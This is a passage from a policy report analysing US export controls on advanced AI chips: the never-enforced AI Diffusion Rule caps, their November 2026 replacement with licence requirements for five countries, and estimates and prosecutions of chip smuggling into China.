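An American company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's national cap, but the company's chips would not have counted towards the cap. To use its full 25 per cent, the company would have had to build in at least four middle-group countries. Once it reached the limit in Malaysia, it would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each further chip there.

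Because these limits were percentages, they rose as a company grew. They would have kept most of each big cloud company's compute in the United States and its closest partners, while still allowing the company to expand in Southeast Asia.

National status was open to companies from the top and middle groups and applied to one country at a time. BIS capped the number of chips each operator could have installed in that country, and the cap rose every quarter until 2027. It went from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS aimed to keep the caps about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

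Applicants for either status could not have ties to military or intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict, including through joint research. They had to remove Chinese-made advanced AI chips and certain Chinese networking equipment from their supply chains, and to disclose all but very small investments from China. Operators with national status also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could verify that the chips were still in the country.

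The following table converts the rule's fixed limits. The last column shows how few of the newer chips some of them would have allowed.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| National cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 | 26,300 |
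| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 269,900 | 71,200 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 84,400 |

In early 2025 a country's cap was larger than the ceiling for a single national operator, but by 2027 the operator's ceiling would have been more than six times the country's cap. BIS chose to keep the country cap flat so that it would become more restrictive over time and "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated status.

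"National cap" is also a slightly misleading name, because the cap applied only to compute going to operators BIS had not validated. BIS did not limit how many validated operators a country could have, so a country whose operators were all validated would have had no fixed ceiling. For example, three validated national operators in Malaysia could together have had 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, on top of the chips under the cap.

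### Why BIS capped totals

Before 2025, BIS focused on keeping even small numbers of chips away from China and other countries of concern. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it turned its attention to large numbers of chips in countries that were not themselves of concern. BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, which should be located where the risk of diversion or misuse is low.

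Officials who judge each sale separately can miss a build-up of this kind. Suppose 30 companies in one country each apply for 5,000 H100s. Each order has too few chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time, and each buyer looks respectable, so an official has no good reason to refuse any of them. If BIS approves them all, the country ends up with 150,000 chips, which the companies might later pool, rent out or resell. A cap gives officials a reason to refuse further orders before the country's total gets that high.

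BIS also argued that it could not fully trust its own judgement of buyers. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and it saw some risk of theft or diversion even with a checked buyer in an allied country. If officials sometimes approve the wrong buyer, a cap limits how many chips can be stolen or diverted. BIS hoped that slowing the spread of chips would also give governments time to study the dangers of each generation of models before the largest clusters were built everywhere.

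The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, because a thief who copies the weights no longer needs the chips to train the model. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone can download, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

BIS said the national cap would still let companies in the middle group develop any model short of the frontier. This was about right for early 2025. If a country ran its whole allowance of 49,900 H100s as one cluster at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in about three weeks and reach 10²⁶ operations in two months. At the time, nobody was known to have published the weights of a model trained with that much compute.

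If the danger is one very large cluster, a national cap limits the wrong thing, because 49,900 chips in one building are far more useful for training than the same number spread across 50 companies. A cap per operator fits that danger better, and BIS already had one for validated end users. The national cap makes more sense as a limit on the number of chips available to smugglers and Chinese tenants.

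Country caps are crude even as a way to reduce leaks to China, because they limit a country's capacity without changing the share that reaches Chinese users. Suppose two countries each have 50,000 H100-equivalents, and 20 per cent leaks from the first but only 0.2 per cent from the second. Halving both caps would prevent a leak of 5,000 in the first country and 50 in the second, while American companies would lose the same amount of sales in each. A government that can tell the two countries apart should treat them differently, but a uniform cap is easier to defend if the government can't distinguish them.

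### The objections

The ranking of allies caused much of the anger. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the top group, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. A German company could have bought chips for Munich without a licence, but a Polish company buying the same chips for Warsaw would have needed one unless it stayed under 1,700 H100-equivalents a year. BIS's explanation of the list gave its two criteria but did not assess individual countries, so the Polish government could not tell which criterion it had failed.

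BIS could answer that the ranking was not final, because Poland could double its cap by giving assurances and Polish operators could seek validated status. These options would probably have solved most of the practical problem for a country with a few large data center companies, but Poland would still have faced the insult of having to give assurances that Germany did not have to give.

The cap also did not depend on a country's population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Singapore, with about six million. Population is irrelevant if the only aim is to stop a stock of chips from becoming large enough to be dangerous. But BIS also wanted the benefits of AI to reach people around the world, and an equal cap for India and Singapore is hard to justify by that standard.

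Another complaint was paperwork. Sellers needed a separate licence for each capped country, with purchase orders and TPP calculations, and national operators needed a separate authorization for each country they built in. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions. It pointed to its exceptions for small orders and for top-group companies, and promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate. But the number of submissions is a poor measure of the harm from delays, because one late licence can hold up a data center worth billions of dollars.

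The most serious objection was that Chinese suppliers would benefit. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says critics feared that competitors would fill the gap left by American companies and eventually match them. A country that had used up its cap in 2026 might have turned to Huawei, and its engineers would then have learned to write software for Huawei's chips.

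BIS had a partial defence in the conditions for validated status. An operator that wanted hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips had to give up Chinese ones, which gave the largest buyers a strong reason to stay with American suppliers. Huawei also had little to sell. Even on CFR's generous assumptions, its 2026 output would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want Huawei's chips too. I would therefore expect few countries to have switched to Chinese chips by 2027.

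The objection is stronger over a longer period. Developers who have learned one company's software are reluctant to switch, so even modest Huawei sales in 2027 might have led to larger ones later. BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, which would have given it some chance to respond.

BIS's general answer to the charge that it was holding other countries back was that it placed no new limits on using finished models through apps or programming interfaces. A company in a capped country could still have used the best American models running in a data center in Virginia. That helps a bank in Jakarta that wants a chatbot, but not an Indonesian company that wants to train its own model or a government that does not want to depend on servers in another country.

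It is unclear whether the caps would have reduced Chinese access to compute by much. Zakaria's central estimate is that Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than 20 times the standard national cap. Operators without validated status could not have supplied that much from a handful of countries. But American cloud companies could have kept building in Malaysia under their percentage limits, so the effect would have depended heavily on which customers BIS let them serve.

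### Repeal and replacement

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Morrison Foerster concluded that BIS seemed to have accepted the critics' arguments, at least for the moment. The administration also preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time, as it did with the Gulf states.

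The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to the blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it planned to repeal the caps and would not enforce them. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO considered it too early to review the planned repeal but found that the decision not to enforce the caps was a rule. The act required BIS to submit that decision to Congress, but it had not. The unenforced caps stayed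 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

This was awkward for companies because parts of the AI Diffusion Rule codified older BIS guidance. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether those parts still applied.

In its November 2026 rule, BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights. It kept a licence exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the bottom group receive chips to develop, produce or store them. Without this exception, a server factory in Thailand might need a licence for chips it only assembles into servers for customers elsewhere.

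The new rule, which BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, has no national ceiling. BIS instead requires licences for some countries and some uses. The change affects buyers very differently:

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company building in Warsaw | Licence above the small-order limit, up to Poland's cap | No licence |
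| Saudi company building in Riyadh | Licence above the small-order limit, up to Saudi Arabia's cap | Licence, no cap |
| Malaysian company building in Johor | Licence above the small-order limit, up to Malaysia's cap | Licence, no cap |
| American cloud company building in Johor | With universal status, up to 7 per cent of its compute | No licence if the seller meets reporting requirements |

The last column assumes that the data center supplies Chinese companies with no more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-equivalents). The new control on remote access applies above that amount.

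American cloud companies gain the most. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let them keep expanding in Malaysia only if they also expanded at home, and now they can build as much there as they like. BIS can still slow a Malaysian competitor by refusing or delaying its licences. If American companies increase Johor's capacity tenfold, BIS will receive reports of the shipments but has no cap it can use to stop them.

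## Proximity: how a country comes to be judged a risk

Now that the caps are gone, BIS controls the flow of chips to a host country mainly by deciding whether shipments there need a licence. A country's closeness to China can't be treated as a single risk factor, because a country can be close in several ways and different countries are close in each. Geography is the most visible of these, since four of the five countries BIS added in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia.

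### What "near" can mean

Physical distance matters least. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so flying it to China from almost anywhere adds well under 1 per cent to its price. Shipping routes matter more, because a smuggler can relabel a crate without attracting much attention in a port where a lot of cargo changes ships and paperwork on its way to China.

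Network delay matters for only some uses of rented chips. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to go from Shenzhen to Johor and back, and at least 164 milliseconds to go to northeastern Brazil and back. People may notice the longer delay in a spoken conversation with an AI model, but not while they wait several seconds for a written answer.

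Chinese companies can also own a data center in a host country or rent space in someone else's. In Malaysia, only Chinese ownership clearly triggered a licence requirement before November 2026.

A large volume of trade helps smugglers, because a few servers are easy to hide among large shipments of ordinary electronics. Import figures can also help officials spot possible smuggling. If a country imports far more AI chips than its data centers have room for, some of the chips have probably been shipped to another country.

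Political alignment describes how far Washington trusts a government. It helps predict what will happen when American officials ask to inspect a warehouse, but it does not measure how many chips are diverted.

| Sense of "near" | Use in the chip rules |
|---|---|
| Distance and shipping routes | Not a stated test, though routes may count towards a "risk of diversion" |
| Network delay | None |
| Chinese ownership | Stated test: a Chinese ultimate parent triggers a licence requirement anywhere |
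| Chinese tenants | Stated test since November 2026, for large amounts of compute |
| Trade volume | Not a stated test, but a surge in chip imports preceded the 2025 draft on Malaysia |
| Political alignment | Stated test, through the country groups |

### The 2023 extension

In October 2023 BIS extended its AI chip controls to more than 40 countries at once by using existing country groups, such as D:1 and D:4. This made the extension quick to write, and it was fairly easy to follow because sellers already checked their customers against these groups.

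However, BIS had drawn up the country groups for other purposes than controlling AI chips. D:1 includes Mongolia and Kazakhstan, which border China, but also Georgia, which is far from it. Jordan is in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. A Chinese company would have had a much better chance of finding chips in Malaysia or Singapore, but BIS left both out of these groups.

BIS said it was closing loopholes in the 2022 controls, according to the trade notice *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* reports more specifically that Biden officials wanted to address smuggling and to see more of what was happening in key markets. The second aim explains why BIS presumed approval for most of the new countries. A licence that BIS nearly always grants stops few sales,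 but BIS learns from each application who is buying which chips and for what.

Critics of the 2022 controls had already warned that they were too broad. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put American products at a disadvantage and wanted its controls to be as focused as possible. The licence requirement for Jordan, which was based on missile concerns, was not very focused, although the presumption of approval kept the burden light.

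BIS also said it gave so little warning in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts before the controls took effect. The same problem arises whenever officials consider adding a country to the controls, because buyers there have a reason to buy quickly as soon as they hear of it.

### The July 2025 draft

In July 2025, people familiar with the matter described a draft Commerce Department rule that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today reported that the aim was to stop China from obtaining Nvidia's processors through intermediaries in those countries.

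There were clear reasons to include Malaysia. Oracle and other companies were investing heavily in data centers there, and trade data showed a surge in chip shipments. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with deceiving customers about where AI servers would end up. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained advanced Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, though he did not refer to any particular country.

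Officials planned two kinds of relief:

- Companies with headquarters in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for a few months after publication.
- Some shipments would have stayed exempt to protect supply chains, since many chip companies rely on Southeast Asian factories for packaging, the step that encases a finished chip for use in a device.

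The draft did not settle the security conditions under which foreign data centers could use American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had hinted at them to Congress the month before, saying that allies could buy AI chips as long as an approved American operator ran the data center and the cloud service connected to it.

BIS never issued the draft in that form. By November 2026 the list had grown from two countries to five, and a standing exemption for American companies had replaced the temporary relief for companies from a few dozen countries. The exemption resembles what Lutnick had described to Congress.

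### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 requirement covers chips and related software and technology, whether they are shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil or moved within those countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule restored the 2023 requirement for the D groups, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced on paper with a worldwide one. Chips already in transit when the new rule took effect could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

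The examples below apply only the five-country requirement, not the exception for manufacturing or the separate control on data centers with Chinese customers.

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Californian distributor ships H100s to a Malaysian company in Johor | Yes |
| A Singaporean company sells its H100s to a Thai company in Bangkok | Yes |
| A data center in Johor sells servers to another Malaysian company in Johor | Yes |
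| A Taiwanese assembler ships servers to a German company's data center in Johor | Yes |
| The same assembler ships servers to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor | No, but the assembler must report the shipment |
| A Malaysian company buys H100s for its data center in Frankfurt | No |

The Frankfurt example shows that BIS treats the five countries differently from China. A Malaysian company faces the requirement only for chips going to one of the listed countries, while a Chinese company faces one wherever the chips are going.

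The exemption applies only if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report monthly to BIS on the equipment, its processing power, the quantities, the recipients and the other participants, according to Queiroz's (2026) article *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* for the Brazilian news site Capital Digital.

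One can reasonably argue for trusting American recipients more. They have executives, bank accounts and contracts in the United States, so prosecutors can reach them easily, and a big cloud company would risk its whole business by letting a few thousand chips disappear. But these deterrents mostly lower the risk of diversion. An American operator can still rent its chips to a Chinese customer, which is why BIS needed the separate control.

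Queiroz points out that the exemption leaves local buyers at a disadvantage. Public projects get no special treatment. The Brazilian government plans to spend about 1 billion reais expanding its supercomputing capacity for AI, and may need American licences for the processors it chooses.

Listing also affects companies that design chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get even an ordinary advanced chip made.

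The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list without writing a new rule, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system and restrictions on their exports to the United States.

### The evidence BIS published

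BIS explains its choice of the five countries using two different standards. In its summary of the November rule, it writes that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". Whether a risk is higher than normal is a factual question that one could answer by comparing the share of chips diverted in each country. Whether it is unacceptable also depends on how much harm each diverted chip does and how much it costs to prevent diversion. A country with an ordinary diversion rate but a very large number of chips might present an unacceptable risk even though its risk is not higher than normal.

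BIS gives no diversion rate for any of the five countries in the summary, and its press release does not name them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the finding of higher risk to Lutnick. Queiroz found that BIS neither identifies a Brazilian company involved in diversion nor presents evidence of any case in Brazil, and calls the listing a preventive decision. In *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), The Brazilian Report also complains that BIS never explains why Brazil is on the list.

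BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose controls without prior notice and comment, so outsiders had no chance to ask for an explanation beforehand.

BIS may have better evidence than it has published. It might want to protect informants or a pending prosecution, and the law generally requires it to keep companies' licensing information confidential. These are good reasons not to name suspects, but weaker reasons to withhold a national estimate, or even a sentence on what kind of risk each country presents.

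Other sources have documented the surge in Malaysian imports, the prosecution in Singapore and the large Chinese tenants in Johor. These make the inclusion of Malaysia and Singapore plausible, even without a figure from BIS. The public case for including Brazil is much weaker.

### Does the list fit the risk?

Distance does not explain the list. The table below, calculated for this report, shows the straight-line distance from Shenzhen, where many Chinese technology companies have their headquarters, and the shortest possible round-trip time for a signal. Real cables are longer, so real delays are higher.

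| City | Distance from Shenzhen | Shortest round trip | On the November 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei, Taiwan | 800 km | 8 ms | No |
| Manila, Philippines | 1,100 km | 11 ms | No |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,700 km | 17 ms | Yes |
| Seoul, South Korea | 2,100 km | 21 ms | No |
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 2,600 km | 26 ms | Yes |
| Tokyo, Japan | 2,900 km | 29 ms | No |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 3,300 km | 33 ms | Yes |
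| Fortaleza, Brazil | 16,400 km | 164 ms | Yes |

Fortaleza is the capital of Ceará, the state where ByteDance plans to use a large data center at the port of Pecém. The Brazilian Report considers this project the most likely reason for Brazil's inclusion. In *Data center no Brasil*, a column for the financial news site InfoMoney, Souza also uses the project to explain why the US government cares who uses chips in Brazil.

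If Pecém is the reason, "diversion" is a strange word for the problem, because ByteDance could use the chips in Ceará without moving any to China. BIS also had a more direct tool in its new control on data centers with Chinese customers, which applies in every country.

One possible explanation, which BIS has not itself given, is that this control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the one TikTok's video feed depends on. A Brazilian operator could therefore have argued that it needed no licence to run the feed, even though the same chips could later be used to train a language model. BIS did not extend the exemption to the requirement for Brazil, so a Brazilian operator must apply for a licence whatever the chips are for.

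The listing has affected the project. Within a week of the rule, Machado da Costa (2026) warned in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* that a US exemption did not guarantee chips for the TikTok data center. By early December, banks were reassessing a $1.2 billion loan, although construction continued, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026).

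TikTok also uses data centers in Ireland and Norway, and Chinese companies also rent chips in Japan, yet none of these countries is on the list. If BIS listed Brazil because of one Chinese tenant, it has not applied that test consistently.

Taiwan is an even harder case. Prosecutors there charged nine people with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to mainland China, including one from Nvidia and two from the American server maker Super Micro, according to Japan Today's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Singapore has charged people as well and is still on the list, so charges alone would not explain Taiwan's different treatment, even if BIS took them as a sign that a government enforces its rules. Singapore also belongs to the partner group A:6, and membership in that group kept Israel out of the 2023 extension.

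Counting prosecutions would be a poor way to choose which countries to restrict, because a government that investigates more smuggling will find more of it. A country with no cases may have no smuggling, or its government may not be investigating.

Japan and Taiwan are probably absent from the list more because of political alignment and practical concerns than because of low risk. Japan is a treaty ally, and a licence requirement for Taiwan could slow chip deliveries to American customers as well. BIS can reasonably weigh these considerations, but doing so means that the list does not simply rank countries by their risk of diversion.

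### Ownership or geography?

The obvious alternative is to look at companies instead of countries. An invented example shows what each approach can do. Suppose sellers receive 100 orders for chips, of which 12 would end up serving forbidden users:

| Test | Orders that need a licence | Forbidden users among them | Forbidden users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country list | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Visible Chinese owner or tenant | 10 | 7 | 5 |

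Here, seven in ten of the orders that the ownership test sends to BIS are a real problem, compared with one in five under the country list. But the test misses every buyer who hides the Chinese connection, and those buyers are the most likely to be smuggling.

In practice, ownership tests have been hard to apply even to companies that don't hide who owns them. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with an ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. A distributor in Singapore can hardly be sure what the rule was if officials cannot agree on whether there was a loophole.

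The ultimate-parent test also works badly for shared ownership. If a Malaysian company and a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List each own half of a data center business headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, it is unclear whether that business has a Chinese ultimate parent. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) addressed such cases by extending the restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own at least half. BIS suspended that measure in November 2025, after a trade truce with Beijing, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

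Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This test is closer to the actual concern than a country list is, because it depends on who pays for the computing. But a percentage allows large providers to serve many more Chinese users than small ones. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent almost half of them to Chinese customers and pass, while one with 5,000 chips would fail if all its customers were Chinese.

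Whether the country or the customer's identity better predicts risk depends on how China might gain access to the chips. For rented compute, the tenant's identity is far more informative than the country, since a data center in Johor that serves only Malaysian hospitals supplies nothing to China. For smuggling, ownership papers are less useful because the buyer may have forged them or paid a local director to sign them. The destination, route and volume of earlier shipments may then be the best evidence officials have.

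### The case for a country list

A country list is also much simpler to apply than a rule based on ownership. A seller can usually tell whether a delivery address is in Malaysia, but may need weeks to trace a chain of shareholders through several tax havens. And a large data center is hard to hide because it needs a building, cooling equipment and a big power supply.

This makes the list fairly resistant to shell companies. A front company in Johor needs a licence like any other company there, even if it hides its owner well, so BIS has a chance to investigate before the chips arrive. If the rule depended only on ownership, a front company that looked Malaysian would not have to apply.

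A smuggler who used to declare Malaysia as the destination can still avoid the licence requirement by declaring the Philippines, and an operator with Chinese customers can build there. The Secretary can respond by adding countries, but only after officials have noticed the change. The exemption for American companies also brings back part of the problem of shell companies, because a front company that passes for American doesn't need a licence, although American investigators can reach it more easily.

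The list's other main advantage is that Washington can offer to remove a country in return for inspections or customs data, whereas a test applied to individual companies gives their government little to negotiate over. Even the possibility of being added might persuade the Philippines to check its imports more carefully.

For this to work, governments need to know what would get them off the list. Before the 2025 draft became public, Malaysian officials had promised under American pressure to scrutinise chip imports, but BIS listed Malaysia anyway. It may have judged that the promise was not enough or that Malaysia had not kept it. But "higher-than-normal risk" gives a government no target to meet, and the next government Washington asks for help may reasonably wonder what it would get in return.

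## Diversion: chips that leave the host country

BIS has published no diversion rate for the five countries on its list, but outsiders have tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China. Prosecutors in several countries have brought smuggling cases, and a few large cases account for most of the documented smuggling.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers extrapolated from known cases. They assumed that chips travel mainly either in small lots through shell companies that buy from resellers, or through real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send part of their stock on to China. They gave each unknown, such as the number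 of these companies, a range of plausible values, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws from the ranges many times.

As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Zakaria, writing for ChinaTalk in April 2026, added an estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. His simulation had put the 2025 figure at 240,000 before American prosecutors announced charges over servers made by Super Micro, and that single case raised it by 30 per cent.

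Epoch AI published the newest of the three estimates at the end of that month. It approached the problem from both ends:

- On the export side, it added up alleged cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each was likely to handle, and added an allowance for chips that bypass them. This gave about 700,000.

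| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Years covered | 2024 | 2024–25 | 2024–25 |
| Median | 140,000 chips | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Range | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 193,500–1,345,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that becomes known. It assumes a central value of about 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Suppose the known cases, after discounting, add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents. If they are 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million.

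The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its model of Chinese sellers on CNAS's work, so a mistake by CNAS could have affected all three.

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI lists as allegedly diverted, so the total depends heavily on the evidence in them. Epoch AI attributes 141,000 to the Supermicro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

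### Why trade data mislead

Nvidia's accounts seem to show a large flow of chips into Singapore. In the financial year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for nearly $23.7 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 18 per cent, according to *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026). Its share rose to 22 per cent, or about $10.2 billion, in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia has not published a figure for Singapore since then.

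These figures record where Nvidia sent its bills. More than 99 per cent of the chips billed to Singapore did not stay there, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Nvidia says a Singaporean billing address does not mean the chips were delivered there, and denies that the figures reflect diversion to China.

For example, a cloud company's office in Singapore might pay for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships straight to Johor. Nvidia would record a sale to Singapore even though the servers never went there, and Malaysian customs would record an import from Taiwan.

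Comparing the CNAS estimate of smuggled chips with Nvidia's billings to Singapore doesn't show what share of Singapore's chips smugglers diverted, because few of the chips on those bills went to Singapore, and many smuggled chips may have been billed to other countries. At $25,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in Epoch AI's list of cases, the 140,000 chips in the estimate would have cost $3.5 billion, or about 15 per cent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore over almost the same period.

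Customs records are better because they track goods rather than invoices, but they miss whatever smugglers do not declare. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 500 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

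The shipments are more useful as evidence of the routes chips take. The five countries BIS added in November 2026 do not include Vietnam or India, although chips for Vietnam have needed a licence since 2023.

### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over the AI servers that went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors said in March that the case involved $390 million of transactions, according to news reports that CNAS cites.

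So far these are accusations. The link to Nvidia chips came from media reports, and the charges are for fraud rather than for breaking US export controls. A conviction would show that the men lied about where the servers would end up, but not necessarily that any servers reached China.

The case is part of a wider Singaporean investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the investigation also involves Super Micro, which has an office in Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had given little help, especially on Super Micro, despite repeated requests. If that is right, the US government is responsible for some of the delay in pursuing diversion through Singapore.

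### The Supermicro servers

American prosecutors brought the largest case in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they charged:

- Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer;
- Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office;
- Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

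The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro.

Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers that were really for Chinese customers. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1 and on to China. Executives at Company-1 allegedly helped prepare false records showing that the firm would use the servers itself.

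The often-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The only amount that prosecutors specifically say went to China is at least $510 million worth, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of Company-1's servers ended up there but give no total, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. By its conversion, $510 million of servers would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

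Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to a fourth count involving obstruction of justice. According to the indictment, he had lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that were already in China. His plea does not establish that $2.5 billion of servers reached China or that the other two are guilty.

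Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

### The Bangkok company

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Company-1 was OBON, a Bangkok firm that plays a key part in Thailand's national AI programme, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. The report, carried by The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), attributes both claims to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

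If Bloomberg is right, the Thai case and the Supermicro case involve the same servers, so adding the "billions of dollars" smuggled through Thailand to the $2.5 billion in the indictment would count those servers twice.

The commentary site Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* overstates what happened when it says that US authorities "publicly flagged" the Bangkok firm in May. The indictment names neither OBON nor Alibaba, and Quartz (2026) reported at the time that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

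In a separate case, American prosecutors have charged three people who, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand. The sum is much smaller than the one in the report about OBON, but unlike that report, this case rests on formal charges that name the accused.

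### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS puts the company's imports at $4.6 billion and found that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

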